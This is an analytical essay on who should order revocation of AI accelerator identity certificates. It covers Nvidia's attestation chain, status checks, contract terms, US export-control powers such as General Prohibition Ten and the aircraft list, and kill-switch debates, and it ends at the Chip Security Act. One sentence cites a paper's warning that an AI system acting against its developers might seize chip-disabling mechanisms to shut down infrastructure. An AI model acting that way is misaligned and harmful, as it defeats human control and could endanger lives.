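# Who may order the revocation of an AI accelerator's identity

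## What revoking a chip's identity means, and who can do it today

AI accelerators are the data-centre chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Recent accelerators carry a cryptographic identity, which consists of a secret key inside the chip and an identity certificate. The certificate is a statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip, signed by the vendor, the company that designed and sold the chip. The vendor can later revoke the certificate by declaring that nobody should trust it any more.

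The United States restricts exports of the most powerful accelerators, but smugglers still move some of them to forbidden destinations. Revoking a smuggled chip's identity is one possible response, though it is not obvious who would order it. The vendor could decide alone, or the decision could go to a court, an international body, or an export-control agency such as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers controls on AI chips. Few authors have addressed this choice directly, so much of the argument relies on comparisons with fields where the rules are older and public.

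### How a chip gets its identity

The scheme uses pairs of keys, in which a secret private key makes signatures and the matching public key lets anyone check them. Nvidia burns a private key into fuses in the silicon when it makes an H100, one of its data-centre GPUs. Much of the design is unpublished, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs it from patents and from the traffic between the chip and Nvidia's software. According to the paper, the key is unique to each chip, nobody can change it, and only one security processor inside the GPU can read it.

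A stranger can't tell who made a chip from its public key alone. A certificate supplies that link, but the stranger then needs a reason to trust whoever signed it, so certificates come in chains. The H100's chain has five certificates. The lowest is for a working key, which the chip derives from its fused secret and from measurements of its firmware, the built-in software it runs. The chip's permanent identity key signs this certificate. The second, the device identity certificate, identifies the particular GPU as genuine. The third and fourth are a provisioner certificate and a model certificate. The fifth is Nvidia's root certificate, which Nvidia signs itself and which a checker has to accept from the outset.

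Nvidia runs the system, which is called Nvidia Device Identity Services. It is a public key infrastructure, meaning a set of keys, certificates and the rules for using them. Nvidia is both the vendor and the certificate authority, the body that uses its signing key to issue certificates and declare them revoked.

Most certificates expire, so an authority that has lost confidence in one can decline to renew it. That does not seem to be an option for chip identities. Intel (2026), which sells a service that checks Nvidia GPUs, publishes a sample result for a newer Nvidia chip. In that sample, the device's certificate chain expires on the last day of the year 9999, while its firmware certificates expire in 2027. Given those dates, the identity will outlast the hardware unless someone revokes it.

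### One status check, step by step

A revocation has no effect until somebody looks it up. The people who do so are relying parties: anyone who checks a chip's certificate before trusting the chip. A typical one is a company that rents a GPU in another firm's data centre and wants some assurance before it loads confidential data. It asks for attestation, a cryptographic proof of what the chip is and what firmware it runs. On an H100, going by Gu and colleagues and by Nvidia's *API Documentation*, the procedure runs like this:

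1. The verifier, a program that the customer runs inside a protected virtual machine, collects the five certificates. Two come from the GPU and three from Nvidia's driver.
2. The verifier discards the root certificate it has received and substitutes its own stored copy. Otherwise a tampered driver could supply a false root, and everything below it would look sound.
3. It checks the signatures, working from the device identity certificate up to the root.
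4. It queries Nvidia's status service about the certificates. A query identifies a certificate by its serial number and by digital fingerprints of the issuer's name and key. It can also include a nonce, a random number for one-time use.
5. The service returns a signed answer with one of three values: good, revoked or unknown. The answer also carries the time at which the service produced it and the period for which it is valid.
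6. If everything passes, the verifier requests a signed report on the GPU's firmware and configuration and compares it with Nvidia's reference values. The user can then put the GPU into its ready state for confidential computing, a mode that shields data from the data centre's own operator.

Nvidia's *Releases* page dates the status service to July 2023, when it covered the H100. Nvidia added its NVSwitch chips in August 2024.

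How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on how recent the answers are. In Nvidia's worked example, from September 2024, the answer is valid for exactly 24 hours. That example concerns a certificate for firmware reference values, so the period for a chip's own certificate may differ. If it is similar, a customer who stores a "good" answer could rely on it for most of a day after Nvidia revokes the certificate. A nonce prevents this because an old answer will not contain the new number, but Nvidia's *Usage* page includes an option to leave the nonce out.

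Nvidia offers Trust Outpost for sites with no outside connection. According to Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* page, it keeps status data on the customer's premises under an agreement with Nvidia. A revocation presumably reaches such a site only when somebody refreshes the stored data.

### When the answer is "revoked"

A customer sees revocation as a failed check. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises customers to stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. The guide covers Nvidia's Python tools, which the company is replacing with a C++ version. Nvidia's remote checking service, which runs the check for customers who prefer not to do it themselves, has separate error codes for revoked and unknown certificates.

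The same failure follows if Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain. The choice of certificate matters to whoever drafts an order, because revoking a device identity certificate affects only one GPU. Revoking the model or provisioner certificate above it would cause the same failure in every GPU whose chain passes through that certificate, including those bought lawfully. To revoke only a smuggled chip's identity, an investigator has to match a shipping record or a seized server to the serial number of the right certificate, and the vendor probably holds the records needed to make that match.

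A certificate authority can also place a certificate on hold, which is a revocation marked as temporary. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which describes how results appear, lists four outcomes for a certificate (valid, expired, invalid, revoked) and a field for the reason. A hold counts as a revocation with its own reason, and it also fills a warning field that other revocations leave empty. Nvidia's *Attestation SDK APIs* page describes a setting that lets the customer accept a certificate on hold, but it is off by default and applies to the certificates in firmware reference files, not to the chip's own identity.

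Revoking a chip's identity does not switch the chip off. The record of the revocation is stored on Nvidia's servers, the program that looks it up runs on the customer's machine, and no step in the procedure sends the GPU an instruction to stop. Users also choose whether the verifier takes the final step of setting the ready state, which Nvidia says requires installing it with administrator rights. Nvidia describes attestation as the gatekeeper for confidential-computing modes, so an owner who leaves those modes off does not need to pass attestation.

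A revoked chip still works wherever nobody checks its status. A smuggler who rents out GPUs would lose any customer who insists on attestation, and the chips might resell for less. But a lab that trains its own models on smuggled GPUs doesn't need to prove they are genuine, so its training would continue as before. Revocation is therefore much weaker than a kill switch, which would disable a chip remotely and which Nvidia publicly opposes. Revocation would become stronger if vendors or governments made something the owner needs, such as driver updates, depend on the chip having a "good" status. It would then matter more who can change that status.

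### Requesting, ordering, executing, reviewing

Revocation involves four jobs, which can be split among different bodies. A requester tells the ordering authority that a certificate should be revoked and why. The ordering authority decides that it must be revoked, and an executor carries out the order with the signing key. If the chip's owner complains, a reviewer may examine the decision and can reverse it. For example, a customs officer could make the request, BIS could issue the order, Nvidia could carry it out and a court could hear the complaint. Nvidia could also do all four jobs itself. The dispute over who should hold the power is about the ordering authority, although the other jobs limit what that authority can achieve.

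Published policies in neighbouring fields divide responsibility for revocation differently. The Connectivity Standards Alliance (2024), the industry group behind the Matter standard for smart-home devices, requires revocation when the certificate's requestor, for example a manufacturer, asks for it "for any reason whatsoever". The certificate authority must then carry out the request. DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority, keeps more of the decision for itself. It authenticates every revocation request and may require the revocation of any certificate involved in a trademark dispute, though it accepts no duty to resolve the dispute.

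The public site for Nvidia's Device Identity Services has headings for "Certificate Policies" and "PKI Guidance", where one would expect to find who may request a revocation and on what grounds. Several searches did not turn up the text under either heading, so it is currently unknown whether a customer or a government has any recognised standing to request one. Unless a law gives the decision to someone else, it falls to Nvidia by default, because Nvidia is the one able to carry out the revocation.

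It is much clearer that Nvidia holds the executing key. Nvidia's *TPM Certificates* (2026) gives the most explicit description, which covers its switch trays, the networking units that connect GPUs. Nvidia keeps the root authority in its own service and the next level down at its headquarters, with further authorities for each manufacturing facility. Outsiders can download the public certificates for these units from Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* page, but can use them only to check signatures. For GPUs, the worked example of a status answer also suggests that Nvidia holds the key, because the certificate behind the signature names Nvidia Corporation as both holder and issuer.

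Nvidia still controls revocation when a customer uses another company's verifier. Intel's service can examine GPU evidence with a component that the customer installs locally, but that component fetches certificate status from Nvidia. An agency or a court might order a revocation, but Nvidia would have to sign it, unless several bodies shared the key through a threshold signature, which requires a minimum number of key holders to sign.

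Relying parties may be able to reduce their dependence on the vendor. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, has a draft specification for provisioning device identities, with contributors from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom. Under the draft, a data-centre operator that takes delivery of a chip, or a tenant that leases it, can issue its own identity certificate for the chip. Their verifiers then check the chip's identity against the operator's or tenant's root key instead of the vendor's. The issuer relies on the vendor's certificate system only when it issues the certificate.

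The contributors want this as insurance in case an attacker compromises the vendor's keys. But it would also let an operator keep trusting a chip whose vendor certificate Nvidia has revoked, for whatever reason. The draft puts certificate revocation out of scope and says only that permanently revoking one of these certificates requires a separate mechanism, such as a published revocation list. Each issuer would therefore decide for itself who may order a revocation. Some hardware does not allow this arrangement. Nvidia's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) page says that Nvidia does not support attestation certificates from anyone else for the external security chips that guard some of its systems.

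### Why diversion is an awkward fit

A chip is diverted when it goes to a place, user or use that its export authorisation does not allow. The clearest example is smuggling across a border. A chip can also be diverted without leaving the building named on its licence, if the operator uses it for a forbidden customer.

The Connectivity Standards Alliance requires revocation when the binding between a device and its key is no longer valid, for example because someone has stolen the private key or disclosed it without authorisation. A thief with the key can pass off another machine as the genuine device, so a certificate that was accurate when issued becomes misleading. But a diverted accelerator is still the chip that Nvidia made, its key has never left the silicon, and everything in its certificate is still true. Revoking that certificate means withdrawing a true statement to make the chip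 less useful to whoever has it.

DigiCert allows itself to demand revocation over a trademark dispute, even though such a dispute does not compromise a key. Smuggling does not compromise a key either, but a rule that lets a manufacturer revoke for any reason would cover it. The difficulties with revoking a smuggled chip's identity are practical, and several of them affect who should decide.

One problem with revoking a chip's identity over an export violation is that relying parties would misread the result. A customer who sees "revoked" has good reason to fear that the chip is counterfeit or that an attacker can read the data on it, when the data may be safe. The reason field could show the difference, but Nvidia's reference for results explains only the value for a hold.

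Gu and colleagues describe an attestation report made up of 64 records of the chip's firmware and configuration, plus data that identify the driver and firmware versions. This is enough to detect altered firmware, but the report does not include which country the chip is in or who is paying to use it. Proof of diversion therefore has to come from outside the certificate system, from customs papers, inspections or informants, and somebody has to weigh that evidence.

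When a thief takes a key, the rightful owner usually wants the certificate revoked and can prove standing to ask. DigiCert, for instance, may authenticate a revocation request through the use of the certificate's private key. After a chip is diverted, by contrast, the person who has it can make it sign things but has the least reason to ask for revocation. The request comes from an outsider, against the wishes of the holder, who may be a later buyer who knew nothing of the smuggling.

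Finally, a chip's diversion can end, unlike the theft of its key. Police may seize the chip and return it to its lawful owner, or the government may grant a licence for its current location. A certificate hold therefore suits diversion better than permanent revocation, provided that somebody has the authority to lift it.

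## The case for the vendor deciding alone

Nvidia already has most of what an ordering authority needs. It holds the signing key, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone else to act. It has sales records, which should at least identify the first buyer or distributor of each chip. It can also learn something about where chips end up, because its terms for confidential computing (2026) let it collect a customer's IP address along with the device certificates that uniquely identify a GPU. If a GPU sold to a Malaysian firm sent its evidence to Nvidia's checking service from an address in Shenzhen, Nvidia could notice before any government did. The terms allow this collection only for running the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting, so Nvidia would have to argue that catching smugglers counts as security.

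Any other authority would have to gather evidence, much of it from Nvidia, write an order, and wait for Nvidia to carry it out. Nvidia could revoke an identity on suspicion, probably within hours. Speed matters most while smuggled servers are still for sale, because a buyer who checks a chip's status can decline to buy, and matters less once the chips are running for an owner who never checks. Nvidia could also start with a certificate hold, ask the customer to explain, and lift the hold if the explanation is good.

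The vendor can also claim the buyer's consent, since the buyer accepted its terms. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that controls built into chips could help companies enforce their terms of service. They give the example of Nvidia's gaming GPUs, which some customers have bought and linked in large numbers to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms, because they cost less than data-centre GPUs or because export controls do not cover them. Monitoring use could help a company keep each product in its intended market, so it has its own reasons to want such controls. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues do not argue that companies should decide alone, and they expect government bodies to pursue safety with less influence from commercial incentives.

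The gaming example also shows a problem with relying on contract. Someone who trains a model on lawfully bought gaming cards may have broken Nvidia's terms without breaking any export rule. Nvidia's software licence agreement (2026) also forbids customers to use the software to develop competing products, or to publish most benchmark results without permission. If any breach justified revocation, Nvidia could revoke the identity of Nvidia chips owned by a competitor. To be defensible, the power would have to be limited to breaches of the export clause.

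Some internal check would also help, and Nvidia has the beginnings of one. On 17 November 2026 it set up a committee of three directors, advised by outside experts, to oversee its national security policies and export compliance. The committee will meet at least once a quarter, which is often enough to set a revocation policy and review past decisions, but not to approve each revocation in advance.

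### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

Nvidia has not publicly asked for the power to revoke the identities of diverted chips, and it has argued against the stronger power to disable chips remotely. In 2025 it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a reply to proposals for built-in controls that could do this without the user's knowledge and consent. Nvidia said that its GPUs do not and should not have such controls.

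Most of Nvidia's objections to a kill switch concern security. Attackers could target a switch meant for authorised users, and one control over many chips is a single point of failure. Nvidia's GPUs run in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, so an attacker who captured the switch could do harm far from any AI lab. Nvidia also points to Spectre and Meltdown, two processor vulnerabilities that governments and industry worked together to fix. In Nvidia's view, the law rightly expects companies to remove weaknesses, and a kill switch would add one. The company also expects kill switches would damage trust in American technology.

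Nvidia cites the historical example of the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip offered strong encryption but gave the government access to encrypted data through key escrow, which stored copies of users' keys. Researchers found flaws that could have let outsiders tamper with the system. Nvidia adds that users lost confidence simply because the government had access.

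The comparison fits revocation only partly, because revoking a certificate reveals nothing about the owner's data, whereas escrowed keys could have opened private communications. The worry about central control is more relevant. Someone who stole Nvidia's signing key, or tricked an employee into misusing it, could mark thousands of uncompromised chips as revoked. That danger exists today, but it would grow if Nvidia began to accept reports of smuggling as a reason to revoke, because someone could then also attack a rival's data centre by filing a false report.

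Nvidia accepts software tools that the user controls. It distinguishes a kill switch from optional phone features such as remote wipe, and says it has always supported monitoring software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent.

### What Fleet Intelligence can show

When Nvidia described its Fleet Intelligence tool in December 2025, customers could choose whether to install it, and it could read data from a GPU but not change how the GPU worked. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Neoclouds are specialised cloud companies that rent out GPUs. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the new programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

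The customer installs a small program on each server. According to Nvidia's launch post from May 2026, the program streams data on power use, temperature, performance, hardware errors and configuration to Nvidia's cloud service. It also collects attestation evidence, which Nvidia checks daily or on demand. At launch, attestation worked only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The program could monitor an H100, from the older Hopper generation, but could not prove the chip's identity cryptographically.

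The launch post does not explain how the tool establishes location. TechInformed, summarising a Reuters report on an earlier, unreleased version, said that the software would use the time a chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not two data centres in the same town. Location alone also cannot reveal a forbidden customer who rents the chip from abroad.

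Nvidia says that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. For scale, O'Gara and colleagues give 100,000 H100s as an example of how many a leading developer might use for training. The tool reports only on machines where somebody has installed it, and a smuggler has no reason to install it. It could still help to catch a company that has enrolled its chips and then diverts them. If some of those chips stop reporting, Nvidia has a reason to ask where they went, although chips in a broken server would also stop reporting.

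In its announcement, Nvidia does not specify any consequence for a chip that turns up in the wrong place, such as revoking its identity, withholding software or ending support. Nvidia says only that it will keep inspecting customer sites after shipment to check that products remain where the rules permit. It also has not given a start date for the new requirement.

The only sanction in the press coverage affects a company's standing with Nvidia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers reportedly have to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. That may be enough for companies that want more chips. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) spoke to Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia. He worried that the new US rules could slow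 business with honest customers, but said the firm would adopt the tool if it helped to get approval for GPUs. This incentive doesn't apply to buyers of smuggled chips, who have no such approval to lose.

Under these plans, Nvidia would supply evidence and the government would make the decisions. The announcement also says that Congress and the administration should decide which chips may go to countries of concern, and how many. Nvidia, the vendor best placed to decide alone, has so far left the question of revocation open.

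### What the first buyer agreed to

If Nvidia decided to revoke the identities of diverted chips, it would look first to its contracts. Nvidia's *Terms of Sale* (2025) cover purchases through its online marketplace. Buyers promise to obey US export rules and not to buy for resale, and they own the hardware once they take possession. Nvidia may refuse orders and cancel payments, but no clause lets it disable the hardware or revoke its identity after the sale.

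Large buyers of accelerators probably sign different terms. According to a notice in Nvidia's product documentation, sales are subject to standard conditions supplied with the order acknowledgement, unless the customer has negotiated an individual agreement. Those documents could contain a revocation clause. If they don't, they would be the natural place for Nvidia to add one.

The software licence gives Nvidia more grounds to act. Nvidia may end the licence, with advance written notice, if the customer's use materially breaches the agreement or breaks the law. It may also end the licence when it reasonably judges that the law requires this, for instance because General Prohibition Ten, a US export rule, restricts dealings with unlawfully exported goods. The customer must then stop using the software and destroy all copies. But customers have 30 days to fix a curable breach, which is hard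 to reconcile with the promise of action within hours.

Ending a licence also differs from revoking a chip's certificate. The licence covers software, including the attestation tools, and a customer who loses it still owns a chip with a valid identity. The confidential-computing terms cover the status service but give no grounds for revoking a device's certificate. They do require customers who store Nvidia's results to tell their own users promptly if Nvidia revokes a certificate, and to explain how to fix any security problem. That clause seems meant for technical faults, since a user cannot fix smuggling.

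Support agreements add little. Under Nvidia's *Enterprise Solution Support* (2025), a customer gets support by buying from Nvidia or an authorised reseller. Nvidia can refuse to help the holder of a smuggled chip, but that holder probably never had support.

Nvidia may not need contractual permission to revoke a chip's certificate. The certificate is Nvidia's own signed statement, and a company can usually stop vouching for something unless it has promised to continue. If so, a revocation clause would mainly protect Nvidia from customers who complain afterwards. The public terms contain neither a promise to keep a chip's certificate in good standing nor a right to revoke it over diversion, so Nvidia and a customer could each claim that the omission favours them.

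### Owners who never dealt with Nvidia

A smuggled chip has often been resold several times, and each sale weakens the contractual argument. A contract ordinarily binds only the parties who made it, and customers may not transfer the software licence or the marketplace terms without Nvidia's permission. A lab that buys GPUs from a broker therefore makes no promise to Nvidia through that purchase.

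The lab may make a promise later, by using Nvidia's licensed software. Nvidia treats anyone who uses it as having accepted the agreement, which includes a duty to comply with US export law. A second or third owner who installs Nvidia's attestation tools could therefore enter a direct contract with Nvidia, if the courts concerned accept agreement by use.

An owner can avoid accepting the licence by not installing the attestation tools. The GPU driver is harder to do without, but separate terms govern it. In a rented data centre, the tenant may run the verifier and accept the licence, while the chip's owner accepts nothing. Even an owner who has accepted the licence may not have broken its clause against exporting if the chip was already in the country when they bought it. Nvidia would then have to show that owning or using the chip was itself unlawful.

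Contract is therefore strongest against the first buyer, whom Nvidia can already punish by refusing further sales, and weakest against the person holding a smuggled chip.

### The cost of a wrongful revocation

Suppose that Nvidia misreads a serial number and revokes the identity of a lawful customer's GPU. The customer's tenants see a failed check and leave. If the software licence governs the claim, the customer generally cannot recover lost profits or revenue. Damages are capped at what Nvidia received for the product in the previous twelve months, or at $100 if the software is free. A customer who had paid $50,000 in that period could recover at most $50,000, even if it lost every tenant in a data centre worth far more.

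These limits have exceptions, including fraud and any liability that a company cannot legally exclude. The marketplace terms cap damages at the purchase price, but they do not limit liability for wilful misconduct or gross negligence if the hardware was bought in the European Economic Area or the United Kingdom. A European buyer might argue that revoking a chip's identity on very weak evidence was grossly negligent.

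A customer who is losing tenants may mainly want the certificate restored. Under Nvidia's software licence, most disputes go to courts in Santa Clara County, California, but either party may ask for an urgent injunction in any jurisdiction. So even under that contract, a judge could quickly review a decision the vendor made alone.

Later owners who never accepted Nvidia's terms have no contract to sue on, but the limits on damages in those terms do not bind them either. They would need another legal claim, such as that Nvidia had falsely told customers the chips were unsafe or had wrongfully interfered with the owners' business. It is uncertain whether such a claim would succeed, and it would be weaker if the chips really had been smuggled. But an innocent owner whose chips Nvidia had mistaken for smuggled ones could seek damages for the full loss. A vendor acting on its own initiative also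 could not argue in its defence that a government had ordered the revocation.

The low limits make it easier for Nvidia to act quickly against its customers. They also leave those customers with most of the losses from a mistake, which is a good reason to let someone outside the company review revocations, even if Nvidia makes the first decision.

### Whether revocation is a kill switch

Nvidia describes a kill switch as something built into a chip that can remotely disable it without the user's knowledge and consent. Revocation does not fit that description today, because it leaves the chip running and Nvidia publicly documents the status service. On this reading, Nvidia could revoke diverted chips without contradicting its 2025 statement.

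Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case it decides the buyer shouldn't be driving. A cloud company that rents out GPUs for confidential work might see revocation in much the same way, because Nvidia can withdraw a chip's certificate remotely without asking, and the owner cannot replace it with one that every customer will accept. The chip would still compute, but the company could no longer sell the service it bought the chip for.

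The narrower reading describes the present system more accurately, but that would change if Nvidia made drivers or firmware stop working on a chip with a revoked identity. Doing so might also conflict with the software licence, in which Nvidia warrants that, to its knowledge, its paid software contains no disabling code at delivery that would make the product unusable.

Some of Nvidia's objections apply whether or not revocation stops the chip from running. Customers abroad may lose trust in a vendor that can withdraw a chip's identity over a suspected export violation.

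## The case for an export-control agency

Smuggling an accelerator breaks public law, whether or not it breaches the vendor's contract with the first buyer. Unlike the vendor's terms, US export rules attach to the chip itself, so a later owner who never dealt with Nvidia can still breach them. If BIS, which administers those rules, could order a revocation, it wouldn't need the holder's consent or a broad reading of a software licence.

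BIS and other departments also decide which chips may go where, so BIS is the natural authority on whether a chip is in the wrong place. The answer can change with policy. Chow (2026) notes in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Trump administration has loosened some restrictions, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its H200 GPUs to China. An H200 smuggled to Shenzhen under the old policy was there illegally, but BIS might later license the same model for the same city. A vendor deciding alone would have to guess how the government now regarded the smuggled chip, whereas BIS could authorise its location and have the hold lifted.

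The agency may have better evidence too. Nvidia has its sales records and whatever data its software sends back. BIS can use customs records, informants, inspections abroad and reports from intelligence agencies, some of which the government could not show to a company. BIS might learn from an intelligence report that two hundred servers were in one building, even if none of them had ever contacted Nvidia. It would still need Nvidia's records to match those servers to certificates.

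*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that profit encourages cloud companies to grant too much access, and suggests that regulation should govern when to cut a customer off, while the company supplies the technical means. Under the same division for chips, BIS would order revocations and Nvidia would carry them out. BIS would not lose a customer by ordering a revocation, although the US government does take revenue from some chip sales.

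### A 2024 proposal for disabling chips remotely

The same paper describes a much stronger power than revocation. A small security processor on each chip would hold a signed digital licence. The regulator would renew the licence periodically, and the chip's producer would administer it. If the licence expired or was illegitimate, the chip would slow down or stop working. Firmware updates could change which uses the licence allowed.

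A chip stays trusted until somebody revokes its identity certificate, whereas a chip with an expiring licence stops working unless the agency renews the licence. Expiring licences would spare BIS from having to find smuggled chips one by one, but a missed renewal, perhaps during a government shutdown, could stop thousands of lawful chips.

The argument for digital licences is that export controls are crude. Governments cannot reliably see how chips are used abroad, so they restrict whole countries and organisations, which also blocks harmless research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a digital licence could let regulators control the use of a chip instead, at lower administrative cost.

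The paper nonetheless calls enforcement built into chips highly speculative and warns of security flaws, loss of privacy and abuse of power. Attackers, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, might use the mechanism to disable computing infrastructure, which could cost a great deal of money and in some scenarios endanger lives. The paper concludes that remote enforcement may be warranted only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and then only in a narrow set of cases.

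*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a regulator could withhold the licence signal from chips diverted to an unauthorised jurisdiction. It considers the main objection political, because whoever can disable chips remotely gains leverage that many states would find unacceptable. The objection is stronger against BIS than against a vendor, because BIS is part of one government. Revocation raises less of this concern than a kill switch does, but a cloud company in Malaysia could still lose customers because of a decision in Washington.

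### Powers BIS already has

BIS gets most of its authority over chips from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Both mainly forbid actions that BIS has not authorised, whereas revocation requires Nvidia to act. None of the powers below mentions a chip's identity certificate, and BIS does not appear to have used any of them to order a revocation, so what follows is an interpretation of general powers.

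Licence conditions come closest to a direct command. BIS can attach conditions to an export licence, and one could require Nvidia to put a chip's certificate on hold within two days of a notice from BIS. Nvidia would accept the condition by using the licence. BIS generally keeps licences confidential, so such a condition could exist without the public knowing. But the condition would cover only chips exported under that licence, so it would not reach a server that a company bought in Texas and then smuggled out. A condition in a distributor's licence would also not obviously bind Nvidia.

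BIS can also send an individual company an "is informed" letter, which notifies it that it needs a licence. Lichtenbaum (2025), a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, explains these letters in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*. For example, BIS might tell Nvidia that it needs a licence to supply software for GPUs at a particular data centre. This would be a quick way to stop Nvidia's help, but Nvidia could comply by withholding the software and would not be obliged to sign a revocation.

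The Entity List is a poor fit because it names organisations, not chips. Exporters generally need a licence to send listed organisations anything the regulations cover. If BIS listed a broker that smuggled GPUs, Nvidia would need a licence to ship the broker more, but the GPUs it had already sold would keep their valid certificates. The broker's owners might also start a new company under another name.

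A temporary denial order can go further, and BIS can issue one without first hearing from the person it targets. The order bars a named person from taking part in US exports and forbids others to service US-exported items that the person owns, possesses or controls. The standard wording defines servicing as installation, maintenance, repair, modification or testing. When Nvidia's remote service examines a GPU's evidence, it is arguably testing the GPU, so an order against the owner might require Nvidia to refuse to examine it. But Nvidia could comply without revoking the certificate, and the ban would stop applying to a chip once it passed to a new owner unconnected with the named person.

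A prohibition can lead a company to do more than the government asked. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

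Nvidia could face a similar choice if BIS forbade it to support some of the GPUs in a data centre and Nvidia couldn't tell which ones. Revoking the identities of all the GPUs there might seem safest. BIS would then have caused the revocation without ordering it, and lawful chips would lose their identities along with the smuggled ones.

### How BIS used a list of aircraft

General Prohibition Ten is the most promising existing power because it concerns the item itself and not only its owners. It forbids anyone to sell, buy, finance, store, use, transport "or otherwise service" an item if they know that someone has broken, or is about to break, the export rules in connection with it. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of a violation.

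BIS used to apply the rule mostly to companies that reported their own mistakes. According to Lichtenbaum, a company that found it had exported something illegally had to stop dealing with the item until BIS gave it permission to resume. After Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS began to use the rule against whole industries.

In February 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to Russia's aerospace industry and later extended the controls to Belarus. On 18 March 2022 it began publishing a list of commercial and private aircraft that had flown into Russia in apparent violation of the rules. BIS warned that anyone, anywhere in the world, who serviced one of these aircraft without authorisation risked prison, fines or the loss of export privileges.

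Publishing the list made it hard for a repair company to claim it didn't know about a violation, so BIS did not have to order each company to stop work or prove separately that each one had known. BIS said the threat "effectively grounded" the aircraft from international flights out of Russia. By October 2023, it had identified hundreds of aircraft.

BIS could publish a similar list of smuggled GPUs by serial number. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China. Nvidia cannot identify the affected chips from that general awareness, but it could do so with a list, which it could compare with its certificates.

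The list would be harder to compile than the one for aircraft. An aircraft has a visible registration number and lands at public airports, while a GPU sits inside a server in a locked building. There are also far more GPUs to find. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of location checks for exported chips, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024.

Listing would also affect a chip less than an aircraft. An airline needs spare parts, trained mechanics and airports that will accept its flights, and many of these are abroad. A lab with its GPUs running may need little from outside except software, some of which it can copy. The list would most affect cloud companies whose customers or suppliers fear US penalties.

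### Is vouching for a chip a service?

The argument for using General Prohibition Ten to force a revocation starts with BIS listing a GPU as smuggled, so that Nvidia knows about the violation. When a customer then asks Nvidia's status service about the GPU's certificate, Nvidia signs an answer saying the certificate is good, which helps the owner rent out the GPU. If giving that answer counts as servicing the GPU, Nvidia has itself committed a violation and must stop.

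Neither BIS nor any court appears to have decided whether vouching for a certificate is a service in this sense. The closest guidance concerns Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that these chips had probably been made in breach of US export rules, which brought them under General Prohibition Ten. BIS officials later told industry groups that a company would be servicing such a chip even by providing updates for software on the computer that contained it, if that software supported the chip's use.

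If a software update is a service to the chip, attestation might be one too. Nvidia's remote attestation service processes evidence from a particular GPU and returns a result that the owner can use commercially. Nvidia would be providing this service after BIS had told it about the smuggling. The rule's phrase "in whole or in part" also suggests that a small contribution could be enough.

But the status check alone is a weaker case. The person asking is often a customer protecting their own data. Nvidia's answer is true, since the chip is genuine, and it changes nothing on the chip. In ordinary speech, confirming that a chip is genuine is hardly servicing it. Lichtenbaum thinks the legal basis is unclear even for the officials' view of software updates, because the company arguably does nothing to the chip itself and BIS has not set out its reasoning in an official document. Applying that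 view to a signed answer about a certificate would stretch it further.

Even if BIS won this argument, Nvidia would only have to stop providing the service. It could refuse to answer, or return "unknown" instead of "good", without declaring the certificate revoked. The result might be much the same for a customer, since a cautious verifier would reject the chip in any of these cases. But the difference would matter to the owner, because Nvidia would have made no public declaration against the chip and could resume its answers as soon as BIS gave permission.

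BIS might also bypass Nvidia. General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone from using an item they know is connected to a violation, so a company that rented time on a listed GPU could be liable. That would give it a reason to check the GPU's serial number against the list. This would work for customers who follow US law and can get the serial number from the data centre, though Nvidia's cooperation would make the check much easier.

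The argument is reasonably good for software updates and remote attestation, but doubtful for a reply that only reports status. It lets BIS threaten Nvidia with penalties for continuing to help, but gives BIS no clear power to order a revocation.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon add to these powers. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). In June the bill's sponsor, Huizenga, offered a revised text in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

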